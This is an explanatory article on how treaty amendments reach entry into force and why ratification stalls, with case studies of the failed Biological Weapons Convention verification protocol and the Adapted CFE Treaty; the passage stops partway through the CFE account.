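# Treaty amendments stalled by slow or failed ratification

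## The steps between an agreed amendment and a binding one

A treaty amendment is a formal change to the text of a treaty already in force. An amendment that governments have agreed on and announced does not yet bind any of them. Each state must still ratify the new text, which means formally consenting to its obligations, and usually a minimum number of states must do so before the text takes legal effect for any of them. The date it takes effect is called its entry into force. The ratification lag is the time from adoption of the text (or from signature, where states sign at once) to that date. The lag can last many years, and some texts never take effect. Three well-known texts that ran into trouble on the way to entry into force are a protocol on biological weapons, a revision of the limits on tanks and artillery in Europe, and an extension of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

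The rules for amending a treaty come partly from the treaty itself and partly from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies general treaty law. Delegates adopted the convention on 22 May 1969, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. Most of its provisions on amendment apply only when a treaty has no rule of its own, so drafters are free to replace them. Parties to a future treaty on artificial intelligence would go through the same steps each time they wanted to amend it.

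### Amendments and protocols

An amendment changes the text of an existing treaty. A protocol is a separate treaty that adds to an existing one and binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* accordingly lists protocols as a kind of treaty and amendment as an action states take on a treaty. For example, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a protocol to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, with its own parties and conditions for entry into force. The Doha Amendment of 2012 changed the text of the Kyoto Protocol.

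A text's title is a poor guide to whether it amends a treaty. In 1947, for example, states used a text titled "Protocol" to amend two older conventions on the traffic in women. States have also often used "amendment", "modification" and "revision" interchangeably, according to the United Nations' drafting guide *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

The difference between a protocol and an amendment affects timing. The negotiators of a protocol write its conditions for entry into force, but an amendment usually has to meet conditions in the parent treaty, which other people wrote years earlier with no particular change in mind. The 1999 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is one exception. It has its own clause, requiring twenty ratifications, because the states involved wanted it in force quickly.

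### From proposal to deposit

Negotiation starts with a proposal, which any party can usually make and the treaty's secretariat normally circulates. Under Article 40 of the Vienna rules, the proposal must go to all the contracting states, and each has the right to take part in the decision on it and in the negotiation. Many treaties also require a minimum level of support before negotiation begins, so a proposal can fail for lack of interest before the parties discuss its wording. Under the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict, a proposal reaches a conference only if at least a third of the parties say within four months that they favour holding one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires support from a majority within 30 days.

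Adoption is the negotiating states' decision that the text is final. Under the default rule in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text or, at an international conference, a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. A treaty can set a different rule for its own amendments. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires a two-thirds vote, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a majority with no negative votes, so one state can block an amendment. One state can also block an amendment in negotiations that run by consensus, even without a formal vote.

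Once an amendment is adopted, its clauses on how states consent, how it enters into force and what the depositary does apply immediately under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although adoption commits no state to the substance. Without that rule, ratifications could not validly be counted towards an amendment that is not yet law.

In some cases, states sign an amendment after its adoption. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign, as can a representative with written authority from one of them. Signature may not open immediately. The United Nations Treaty Collection records that the General Assembly adopted the Accra Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents on 15 December 2025, with signature to open only in the second half of 2026. A signature subject to ratification shows that a state intends to seek approval at home, but creates no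 positive duty to carry out the treaty. Many amendments, including the Doha Amendment, go straight from adoption to ratification without being signed.

Domestic approval is the step with the fewest outside constraints. The government submits the text to whatever body its constitution requires, commonly the legislature, and may need new laws before it can comply. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) makes clear that there is generally no time limit. A government can lose the vote, never call it, or hold the text back until another state meets a separate demand, a practice known as linkage. It may also lack the capacity to ratify. The UN Secretary-General's Millennium Report (2000) attributed many countries' limited participation in treaties to a shortage of expertise and resources, especially where a treaty needs national legislation. For these reasons, a missing ratification is weak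 evidence that a state opposes the amendment.

After a parliament approves an amendment, the government must still draw up an instrument of ratification, signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It must then deliver the instrument to the depositary, the government or official that receives these documents and announces when the conditions for entry into force are met. Some treaties use the terms "acceptance" or "approval" instead of "ratification", with the same legal effect. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 treaties, and for these the instrument takes effect only on deposit at UN headquarters in New York. A state is not counted towards entry into force until its government deposits the instrument, even if its legislature has approved the amendment. The depositary's list, not news of parliamentary votes, therefore shows how close an amendment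 is to entry into force.

### How thresholds work

The threshold is the number or list of ratifications a text needs to take legal effect. Article 24 leaves it to the treaty or the negotiating states. If neither sets one, the text enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. The United Nations drafting guide notes that this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Drafters choose a threshold instead, and thresholds vary widely. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two states, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

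Amendment thresholds are commonly set as a proportion of a treaty's parties. The Kyoto Protocol requires acceptance by three quarters of its parties. With 192 parties, that means 144 acceptances, so at least 49 parties must hold out to block an amendment. If a treaty has 30 parties and all of them must ratify, far fewer ratifications are needed, but any one state can block the amendment by doing nothing.

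Requiring every party to ratify can make an amendment likely to fail even when each party is likely to ratify. Suppose that each of 30 parties has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within a given period, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent. If each party's chance is 99 per cent, the figure rises to about 74 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since allies tend to act together. This can help or hurt an amendment's chances, because a whole bloc may ratify or withhold ratification at once.

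Some thresholds require particular states to ratify, as well as a minimum number. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Naming states makes sense here, because a test ban without the countries that have nuclear reactors would achieve little. According to the drafting guide, conditions of this kind normally delay entry into force.

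A proportion also depends on the date on which the parties are counted, which drafters often overlook. Suppose an amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the parties, and 58 of the 90 parties at adoption have ratified it. Two more would suffice. If 30 new states then join the treaty, the threshold rises from 60 to 80, and the shortfall grows from two to 22 unless the newcomers ratify the amendment too. If the treaty does not specify a date, the Secretary-General uses the number of parties at the time of acceptance, which UN lawyers call the "current time" or "moving target" approach. They recommend that drafters avoid the problem by using a fixed number, or a proportion of the states that were parties on the day of adoption.

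After the last necessary deposit, there is normally a waiting period of 30 days to twelve months, which gives states time to pass or activate legislation and the depositary time to notify everyone. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an amendment enters into force on the ninetieth day after the depositary receives the last instrument needed. The Doha Amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, so the depositary received that instrument on 2 October. Once in force, an amendment binds the states that have consented to it. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it does not apply to earlier acts unless the text or the circumstances show that the parties intended this. This matters for an amendment that governs a fixed span of years, because some or all of those years may pass before it enters into force.

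### One treaty in two versions

Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement and applies the ordinary rules on concluding treaties to that agreement. Under Article 40(4), the amending agreement does not bind a party to the treaty that does not join it. The original text continues to govern relations between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that has not.

If a treaty has five parties, A to E, and only A, B and C accept an amendment, the new text applies among those three. The old text still governs any relations involving D or E. Three of the ten pairs of states therefore operate under the amended treaty and seven under the original, although a majority has ratified the amendment. A sixth state that joins later without expressing a different intention becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the unamended treaty governs its relations with D and E.

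An amendment that binds only the states that accept it is untidy but workable for obligations that states owe each other individually, such as extradition. It fails when the treaty creates something that must be the same for all parties. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. When the amendment entered into force on 18 November 2002, it formally bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had ten members for some parties and eighteen for others. The parties avoided this by treating the change as binding on all of them.

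A drafter can prevent the split by providing that an amendment binds every party once it has passed the threshold. The UN Charter does this, as does the general amendment rule of the Rome Statute, under which an amendment takes effect one year after seven eighths of the parties have ratified it. A state may then be bound by an amendment it voted against. Other treaties let certain changes take effect unless parties object by a deadline, a procedure called tacit acceptance.

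Article 41 covers the narrower case of two or more parties changing the treaty only between themselves. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or duties, or concern a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. They must also notify the other parties. Some members of an arms treaty could probably agree to extra inspections of one another, but they could hardly raise their own weapons ceilings, because the other parties accepted limits in return for those ceilings.

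### The duty before entry into force

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a text subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It also applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

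This duty offers limited protection because it forbids undermining the amendment but does not require compliance with it. For example, a state that has signed an amendment lowering arms ceilings need not begin to disarm. A signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify. The convention does not specify when entry into force has been "unduly" delayed, so a state that ratified early and has waited eight years could argue that its own duty has lapsed. Because the duty begins with signature or ratification, a party that only voted to adopt an amendment, in a procedure without signature, does not appear to be bound by it. States that want a stronger commitment can agree on provisional application, which means applying the amendment before it enters into force.

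### Where three texts stopped

The three cases introduced at the outset stopped, or slowed, at different steps.

| Text | Date of agreement | Threshold | Step at which it stuck | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | None | None agreed | Adoption | Never adopted |
| Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (Adapted CFE Treaty) | 19 November 1999 | All 30 parties | Ratification | Signed, never in force |
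| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol | 8 December 2012 | 144 acceptances | Collecting acceptances | In force 31 December 2020 |

The biological weapons protocol is not a case of failed ratification, because states never adopted a text to ratify. A lower ratification threshold or a longer deadline would therefore not have helped. The protocol would also have been a separate treaty alongside the 1972 convention rather than an amendment to it.

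Some states ratified the Adapted CFE Treaty, but it could not enter into force, even among them, until all 30 parties had ratified it. The entry for the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, lists Istanbul as the place of conclusion and gives no date of entry into force.

The Doha Amendment, by contrast, did enter into force, on the last day of the period whose emissions it was meant to limit. The UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat, says 144 acceptances were required, not counting the European Union's. The amendment reached that number a little under eight years after it was adopted.

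## Getting a text adopted: the biological weapons protocol

The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention was never adopted, so states had nothing to ratify. The negotiators worked by consensus, and the United States blocked the text on 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks. Researchers and former officials have argued since about whether the text deserved to fail and whether it would have failed without the American decision.

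### A ban without inspections

The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

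The gap had two main causes. Many governments thought biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had already renounced its own in 1969, so a ban without verification seemed acceptable if it meant a quick agreement. The Soviet Union also opposed on-site inspection in arms control generally. Britain's 1969 draft of the convention had included a procedure for investigating complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the final text left it out.

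Later events made the lack of verification harder to defend. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Iraq admitted to a programme of its own in 1995. The parties had already returned to verification in 1991, when they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether it was technically possible. The experts assessed 21 measures and reported in 1993 that some of them, used in combination, could strengthen the convention.

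A BWC Special Conference considered the VEREX experts' findings in September 1994. One of its working papers recorded general support for a legally binding instrument and for a working group open to all parties. The paper listed declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important elements, and kept all the VEREX measures open for discussion. The conference then created the Ad Hoc Group, with a mandate to consider appropriate measures, "including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

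The mandate also covered Article X of the convention, under which states promise one another the fullest possible exchange of biological materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries cared about this at least as much as about inspections, because they wanted fewer restrictions on what they could buy. The word "possible" in the mandate also left open how much verification the protocol needed. Governments with different aims could therefore support the mandate in 1994.

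### What the composite text would have required

From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked the wording still in dispute. By 2001 it had grown to 343 heavily bracketed pages, according to the US government publication *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001). On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, circulated an alternative "composite text" of about 210 pages (218 by the American count), which replaced the brackets with his own compromises. He hoped to finish the negotiation before the convention's next review conference, in November.

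The compliance system would have begun with each state submitting an annual declaration of the facilities and activities that mattered most to the convention, such as biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and work with listed pathogens and toxins. A new international organisation would have received the declarations and employed the inspectors.

Inspectors would then have visited some of the declared facilities, chosen at random. The visits did not imply an accusation, and were meant to encourage governments to declare accurately, since any declared site might be chosen. The host state would have controlled what the inspectors saw.

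If an entry in a declaration looked incomplete, or a government appeared to have left out a facility, another state could ask for clarification under a separate procedure. The two sides would exchange written answers and consult, and a visit could follow if doubts remained.

A state that believed another had breached the convention could request a challenge investigation of a particular facility, declared or undeclared, or of a place where it suspected that someone had used a biological weapon. These investigations were the part of the system best suited to catching a deliberate cheat, who would have little reason to put a weapons laboratory on a list of sites open to random visits.

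### The collapse, July to December 2001

The Ad Hoc Group's last session before the review conference opened in Geneva on 23 July 2001. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states active in the negotiation spoke in favour of using the composite text to finish the work. On 25 July the head of the US delegation, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the group that his government would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes". The chairman therefore could not win US support by offering revisions.

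The other delegations could in principle have continued without the United States, but Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that most were unwilling to, although an official close to the talks said that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. The delegations spent the rest of the session on a procedural report covering their work since 1996, but they could not agree on whether to blame the United States, even indirectly, for the collapse, and so failed to agree on the report.

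On 7 December, the last day of the review conference, the US delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other governments refused, and Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, the parties settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, but its mandate formally remains in force. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the 2022 decision that set up the present round of talks left the mandate intact.

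### The American case

Mahley began by comparing biological weapons with chemical weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them, and those plants are easy to recognise because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can therefore visit every declared plant regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. He argued that no comparable list of plants exists for biology, because almost any facility that does biological work on some scale could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing.

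Mahley objected that the random visits would deter nobody. States would declare what he described as an almost random set of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that set, which he called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in countries with large biological industries, which he considered the least likely to be building weapons. He did not think more intrusive inspections would solve the problem. US officials had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

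He also argued that the visits would do harm. A biotechnology company's production capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. Companies could use the safeguards in the text to restrict what inspectors saw, but they would have to use them so often that a rival or an unfriendly government could present this as evidence of guilt. Biodefence raised a similar problem for the United States, which had the most extensive programme that any participant had described. Narrow declaration rules would let another state hide weapons work in facilities it did not have to declare, while broad ones would expose sensitive American research.

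Even a text that met these objections would have needed the consent of the US Senate. Mahley said that his delegation had repeatedly told the group which provisions were needed for Senate consent, that the composite text violated some of them, and that he could not predict with reasonable probability that the United States would ever become a party. He added that some delegations were treating the protocol as a trade agreement. That same week, one had asked to delete references to confidential commercial information. Another demand was to dissolve export control arrangements among the protocol's members once it entered into force. The main target of such demands was the Australia Group, in which countries including the United States coordinate their export controls on equipment and materials with weapons uses.

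The rejection was narrower than it first sounded. In the *Transcript* (2001) of his press conference shortly afterwards, Mahley said that challenge investigations were not among his government's major difficulties with the protocol and might have some value in a different framework. He did not rule out a future protocol but said it would have to be radically different. He also denied that the pharmaceutical industry had dictated the decision.

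### The Bradford reply

Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims answered the American statement point by point in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), a University of Bradford paper, and called the decision a huge mistake. They argued that because the Ad Hoc Group's task was to strengthen the convention, the convention with the protocol should be compared with the convention alone, which has no mandatory declarations and no visits.

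They also rejected the description of the declared facilities as nearly random. The negotiators had spent years choosing which kinds of facility a state would have to declare, based on their relevance to weapons work. A high-containment laboratory or a vaccine plant is a more plausible site for a weapons programme than a brewery, although a brewery also has fermenters. Under the rules, if a state left out a laboratory that plainly met the criteria, other governments could also have questioned the omission. Mahley accepted the same reasoning for chemical plants.

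The chance that inspectors visit an illicit site depends heavily on whether the declaration rules capture it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 facilities capable of weapons work and declares 100 of them, and that inspectors visit five of the 100 each year. If the declared set is a random draw, the chance that they visit one particular illicit site in a given year is 1 in 100 times 1 in 20, or 1 in 2,000. If the rules do capture that site, the chance is 1 in 20 a year, or about 40 per cent over ten years. These figures cover only the chance of a visit, and Mahley thought inspectors would almost certainly not notice anything once they arrived.

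The Bradford authors answered concerns about trade secrets and biodefence by pointing to the limits that the text placed on inspectors. The United States had already accepted more intrusive inspections of its industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States were also supposed to exchange information on their biodefence programmes every year as a confidence-building measure, so part of what the protocol would have disclosed was not secret. This reply is persuasive for ordinary commercial sites but less so for classified biodefence work, since governments decide for themselves what to put in their annual reports.

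The two sides largely judged the text by different aims. Mahley asked whether it would uncover a hidden weapons programme, and he was probably right that random visits would seldom do so. Pearson and his colleagues asked whether it would make such a programme harder to hide and give other states firmer grounds for questions, a lower standard that the text had a better chance of meeting. The American review found 37 problems with the draft, but that does not show that the convention was better off without a protocol.

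American officials also disagreed. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Both had an interest in the answer, but if Harris was right, the conditions Mahley had been repeating since 1995 were more negotiable under Clinton than under Bush.

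### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Kenneth Ward argued in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004) that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did, because of the group's mandate and the demands of other states. The mandate does seem to have made agreement harder, because it put security measures and the exchange of technology into one instrument without saying how far either should go. Each camp could then hold up the part it disliked until it got enough of the part it wanted, and under the consensus rule nobody could outvote it.

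In May 2001, China, Cuba, Iran and several other states issued a joint statement saying that the rolling text, a 343-page draft full of bracketed disputes, should remain the basis of negotiation. They resisted replacing it with the chairman's compromise, known as the composite text. If the composite text had needed only American support to be adopted, these states would have had little reason to defend the unresolved draft. The statement therefore counts against the simplest account, that a single government wrecked a finished agreement.

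It does not prove Ward's larger claim. Two months later nearly every delegation spoke in favor of using the composite text, so some of the resistance in May may have been bargaining. But delegations could accept the text as the basis for a final round without being willing to adopt it unchanged, and the demands on export controls that Mahley quoted came from July, after delegations had supposedly changed their minds. Once reports spread that the United States would refuse the text, other governments could also praise it freely, since they no longer expected to be bound by it.

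The talks ended before the final week of bargaining, so nobody can now say what China or Iran would have accepted then. The evidence suggests that the American decision was enough to end the talks, and that without it adoption was possible but far from assured, with export controls the most likely point of failure. The dispute over export controls has also held up the current talks, in which the United States is still taking part.

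### Verification talks in 2026

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and also works by consensus. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but its December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), a daily report by the specialist Richard Guthrie.

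On verification, the group has drafted a recommendation to set up another group; it is not drafting a protocol. Under the October 2025 draft, since revised, the new group would develop compliance and verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". It would consider on-site and off-site checks, mandatory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches and perhaps a dedicated organisation, all of which the composite text had contained in some form. Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes a clear consensus in February that the next review conference, in 2027, should create this group.

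There is less agreement on what it should do. In February the US delegation wanted verification to focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X. At the ninth session, in August, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the last day, delegations accepted a Dutch compromise, which follows the structure of Article I, on several of the topics for discussion.

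CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of August, formally or in informal consultations. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), transfer controls remain deeply contested, with some states pressing for easier access to materials and technology and others defending their right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

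Success in December would still leave a verification treaty a long way off. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would report, again by consensus, to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states call a special conference sooner. Governments would then decide what to do with its recommendations, 38 years after the Special Conference gave the Ad Hoc Group its mandate.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed a different approach, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the convention. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in a personal newsletter and a weak source for the details, says that the State Department has since described specific applications at meetings in Geneva. The essay's own version would scan published gene sequences, scientific papers, synthetic DNA orders and equipment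 purchases for suspicious patterns. Such monitoring would avoid the routine site visits to which the US government objected in 2001, but confirming a suspicious pattern would probably still require access to a site.

The proposal seems to have had little effect on the negotiation so far. Guthrie's reports on the August session describe American interventions on legal form, funding, the selection of experts and codes of conduct, but no plan for AI-based verification. The verification section of the October 2025 draft, which appeared only days after Trump's speech, does not include one either. Under the draft, the future group would consider scientific and technological developments that could make new verification measures possible, so the idea could come up again in that group.

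### Warning signs before adoption

There were warnings before the 2001 collapse. Reports that the United States would not back the text had circulated since April, and its delegation had been stating its main conditions since 1995. When asked, Mahley agreed that other states had ignored these conditions or bargained them away. He said in the *Transcript* that some disagreed with the conditions, while others wrongly assumed that the United States would give way at the end of the negotiations.

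Their assumption was understandable, since governments often open with demands they later drop. A demand is more likely to be firm when the government ties it to a domestic body whose consent it needs. The US delegation tied its conditions to the Senate, which had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. A negotiator facing such a demand can ask which provisions the legislature would refuse, and check the answer with legislators before building a compromise that depends on them changing their minds.

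The kind of objection also matters. A state that proposes different wording is usually still trying to reach an agreement. Mahley objected that inspections on the chemical weapons model could not work in biology at all, and no redrafting of the visit procedures would have resolved that. His government had raised versions of this concern since the first sessions. If a state whose support is necessary rejects the basic design, the others need to settle that dispute before they spend years on the details, or choose another design.

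A change of government during the talks is a further reason for caution, especially when the new government withholds its position. The Bush administration declined to state its view until it had completed a policy review. Delegations had about four months between the composite text and its rejection to plan for a refusal, but few appear to have done so. They could have asked early on which parts of the text the administration might reject, or prepared a smaller agreement on the challenge investigations, which Mahley objected to least.

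Under a consensus rule, the number of supporters or agreed paragraphs is a poor guide to whether a text will be adopted. More than 50 favourable speeches in July 2001 did not offset one refusal. The 93.5 per cent of paragraphs agreed in August 2026 is less reassuring than it looks, because the remaining text includes the disputes that delegations have postponed for longest. Acceptance of single paragraphs is also provisional until everyone accepts the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined in plenary to confirm wording they had accepted in informal meetings. It is more useful to ask which governments object to the remaining passages and whether the others would go ahead without them.

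In 2001 the other states would not adopt the biological weapons protocol without the United States. When India blocked consensus on the test-ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote that September. But bypassing a state at adoption gains little if the treaty still needs that state's ratification to enter into force. India is one of the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty. It has not signed, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

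## Ratification withheld over another dispute: the Adapted CFE Treaty

The Adapted CFE Treaty got further than the biological weapons protocol. All 30 parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) signed it in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, so its text was final. Most of them refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia never fully withdrew them, and it left the original treaty in 2023.

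### Equal limits for two alliances

The members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the original treaty in November 1990 to reduce the risk of a surprise attack in Europe. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and divided this allowance among its members. By 2008 the parties had cut their arsenals by more than 52,000 pieces of equipment and carried out about 6,000 inspections.

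When the treaty entered into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. Eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. The treaty still treated the former Pact members as one group, even after the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999. Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* quotes a diplomat who had predicted that NATO enlargement would turn the treaty into "political science fiction".

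The treaty also had no procedure for admitting new parties, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could not join. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, they had left its framework when they became independent in 1991.

### The flank agreement of 1996

Russia's first complaint was about the separate limits on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. These limits restricted where Russia could keep equipment on its own territory. After the Soviet collapse, the Russian north Caucasus became a border region with several armed conflicts, and in 1993 Yeltsin asked other governments for higher limits there. Russia exceeded the existing limits when fighting in Chechnya escalated in late 1994.

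In May 1996 the parties agreed on a compromise that applied the old limits to a smaller flank area and higher limits to the area as originally drawn. Kühn's *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (2009) rejects the argument by NATO's lawyers that this only redrew a map and needed no ratification. The parties, which were already applying the agreement provisionally, missed their first deadline of 15 December 1996 and extended the provisional application to 15 May 1997.

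President Bill Clinton sent the agreement to the US Senate about a month before the second deadline. Many senators thought it conceded too much to Russia. But the talks on adapting the whole treaty depended on it, and so did NATO's understanding with Russia about enlargement, which the Senate wanted. The Senate approved the agreement 100 to 0 on 14 May. Dunay reports that every party ratified it and that it entered into force in 1997.

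The Senate attached 14 conditions to its consent. One required the secretary of state to seek the withdrawal of Russian forces from any party that had not agreed to host them, and the Senate committee's report named Moldova. In February 1999, while negotiators were still adapting the treaty, Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reminded Clinton of the conditions. He warned that many senators would regard a new treaty as a failure if Russian troops stayed in Moldova and Georgia.

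### What the adaptation changed

The adaptation talks began in January 1997. The parties had meant to finish in about 20 months but took 34. Their main change was to replace the two group limits with two ceilings for each country. A national ceiling limited the equipment a country owned across the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a country's soil, whoever owned them.

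Most countries set the two ceilings at the same level, so a country at its limit would have to cut its own forces before hosting foreign ones. For example, a country with 1,000 tanks and both ceilings at 1,000 would have to cut its own tanks to 900 before it could host 100 foreign ones.

Temporary deployments were the main exception. A country could exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, roughly a brigade's equipment. In exceptional circumstances, countries outside the flanks could exceed it by three times those amounts. The negotiators deliberately left "temporary" undefined. As Dunay and Zellner explain in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, the United States wanted room for military action while Germany wanted tighter limits, and their dispute held up the talks for almost a year. In 1998 a Russian admiral calculated that NATO's proposals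 would let it add as many as 1,799 tanks in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Russia accepted the exceptions after those three countries and Slovakia agreed to lower their territorial ceilings by a total of 1,700 pieces of equipment.

The adapted treaty also required the host state's explicit consent before another party could keep treaty-limited equipment on its territory, unless a UN Security Council resolution provided for it. General international law already required such consent, but the new rule applied it specifically to tanks, artillery and the other weapons the treaty covered. Each party would have to open 20 per cent of its relevant military units and storage sites to inspection. Russia also accepted ten extra inspections a year in its flank region, according to Wilcox's *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020).

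Finally, the adaptation opened the treaty to new members. Any European state between the Atlantic and the Urals that belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could apply, but the existing parties would decide by consensus whether to admit it. Russia cared about this clause because the Baltic states wanted to join NATO, and no treaty limited the forces that they or their future allies could keep on Baltic territory.

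### The promises made in Istanbul

Russia made its promises on Georgia and Moldova in two documents that accompanied the treaty, the Final Act of the parties' conference and the declaration of the OSCE summit. Both were politically but not legally binding, so neither needed ratification. Ministers from the three countries settled the withdrawal timetables late on the night before the summit.

| Russian commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
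|---|---|---|
| Cut equipment in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces | End of 2000 | Met |
| Close the Vaziani and Gudauta bases in Georgia | 1 July 2001 | Vaziani closed on time; Gudauta stayed open |
| Finish talks with Georgia on the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases | End of 2000 | Missed; withdrawal agreement in March 2006 |
| Remove or destroy treaty-limited equipment in Moldova | End of 2001 | Met in November 2001 |
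| Withdraw all forces from Moldova | End of 2002 | Not met |

The commitments that Russia missed involved separatist regions. Its roughly 2,500 remaining troops in Moldova were in Transnistria, whose authorities obstructed the removal of some 42,000 tons of Soviet-era ammunition. Russia made its withdrawal conditional on a political settlement there. As Dunay observed, the Transnistrian leaders had little interest in a settlement, so the condition allowed Russia to stay as long as it liked. Gudauta is in Abkhazia, which had broken away from Georgia, and Abkhaz leaders argued that the base served peacekeeping. The fate of a treaty among 30 states therefore came to depend partly on two local administrations that were not parties to it.

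### Four ratifications, three deposits

No NATO member ratified the adapted treaty. Belarus deposited its ratification with the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary, on 4 October 2000, Kazakhstan on 14 November 2003 and Russia on 6 December 2004, according to Verdragenbank. Ukraine had ratified the adaptation at home by late 2002 but never deposited the instrument. Accounts that list four ratifications include Ukraine's.

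NATO's stated reason for waiting changed over three years. At Istanbul, Clinton said he would send the treaty to the Senate only when Russia had reduced its forces to the new flank levels, which it far exceeded. In July 1999 Russia had reported 260 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 200 artillery pieces over the limits then in effect, and a second war in Chechnya began soon afterwards. In a December 1999 statement, NATO also mentioned only the treaty's own limits. In May 2000 it added that it sought an early Russian withdrawal from Moldova and Georgia, but it did not yet make this a condition.

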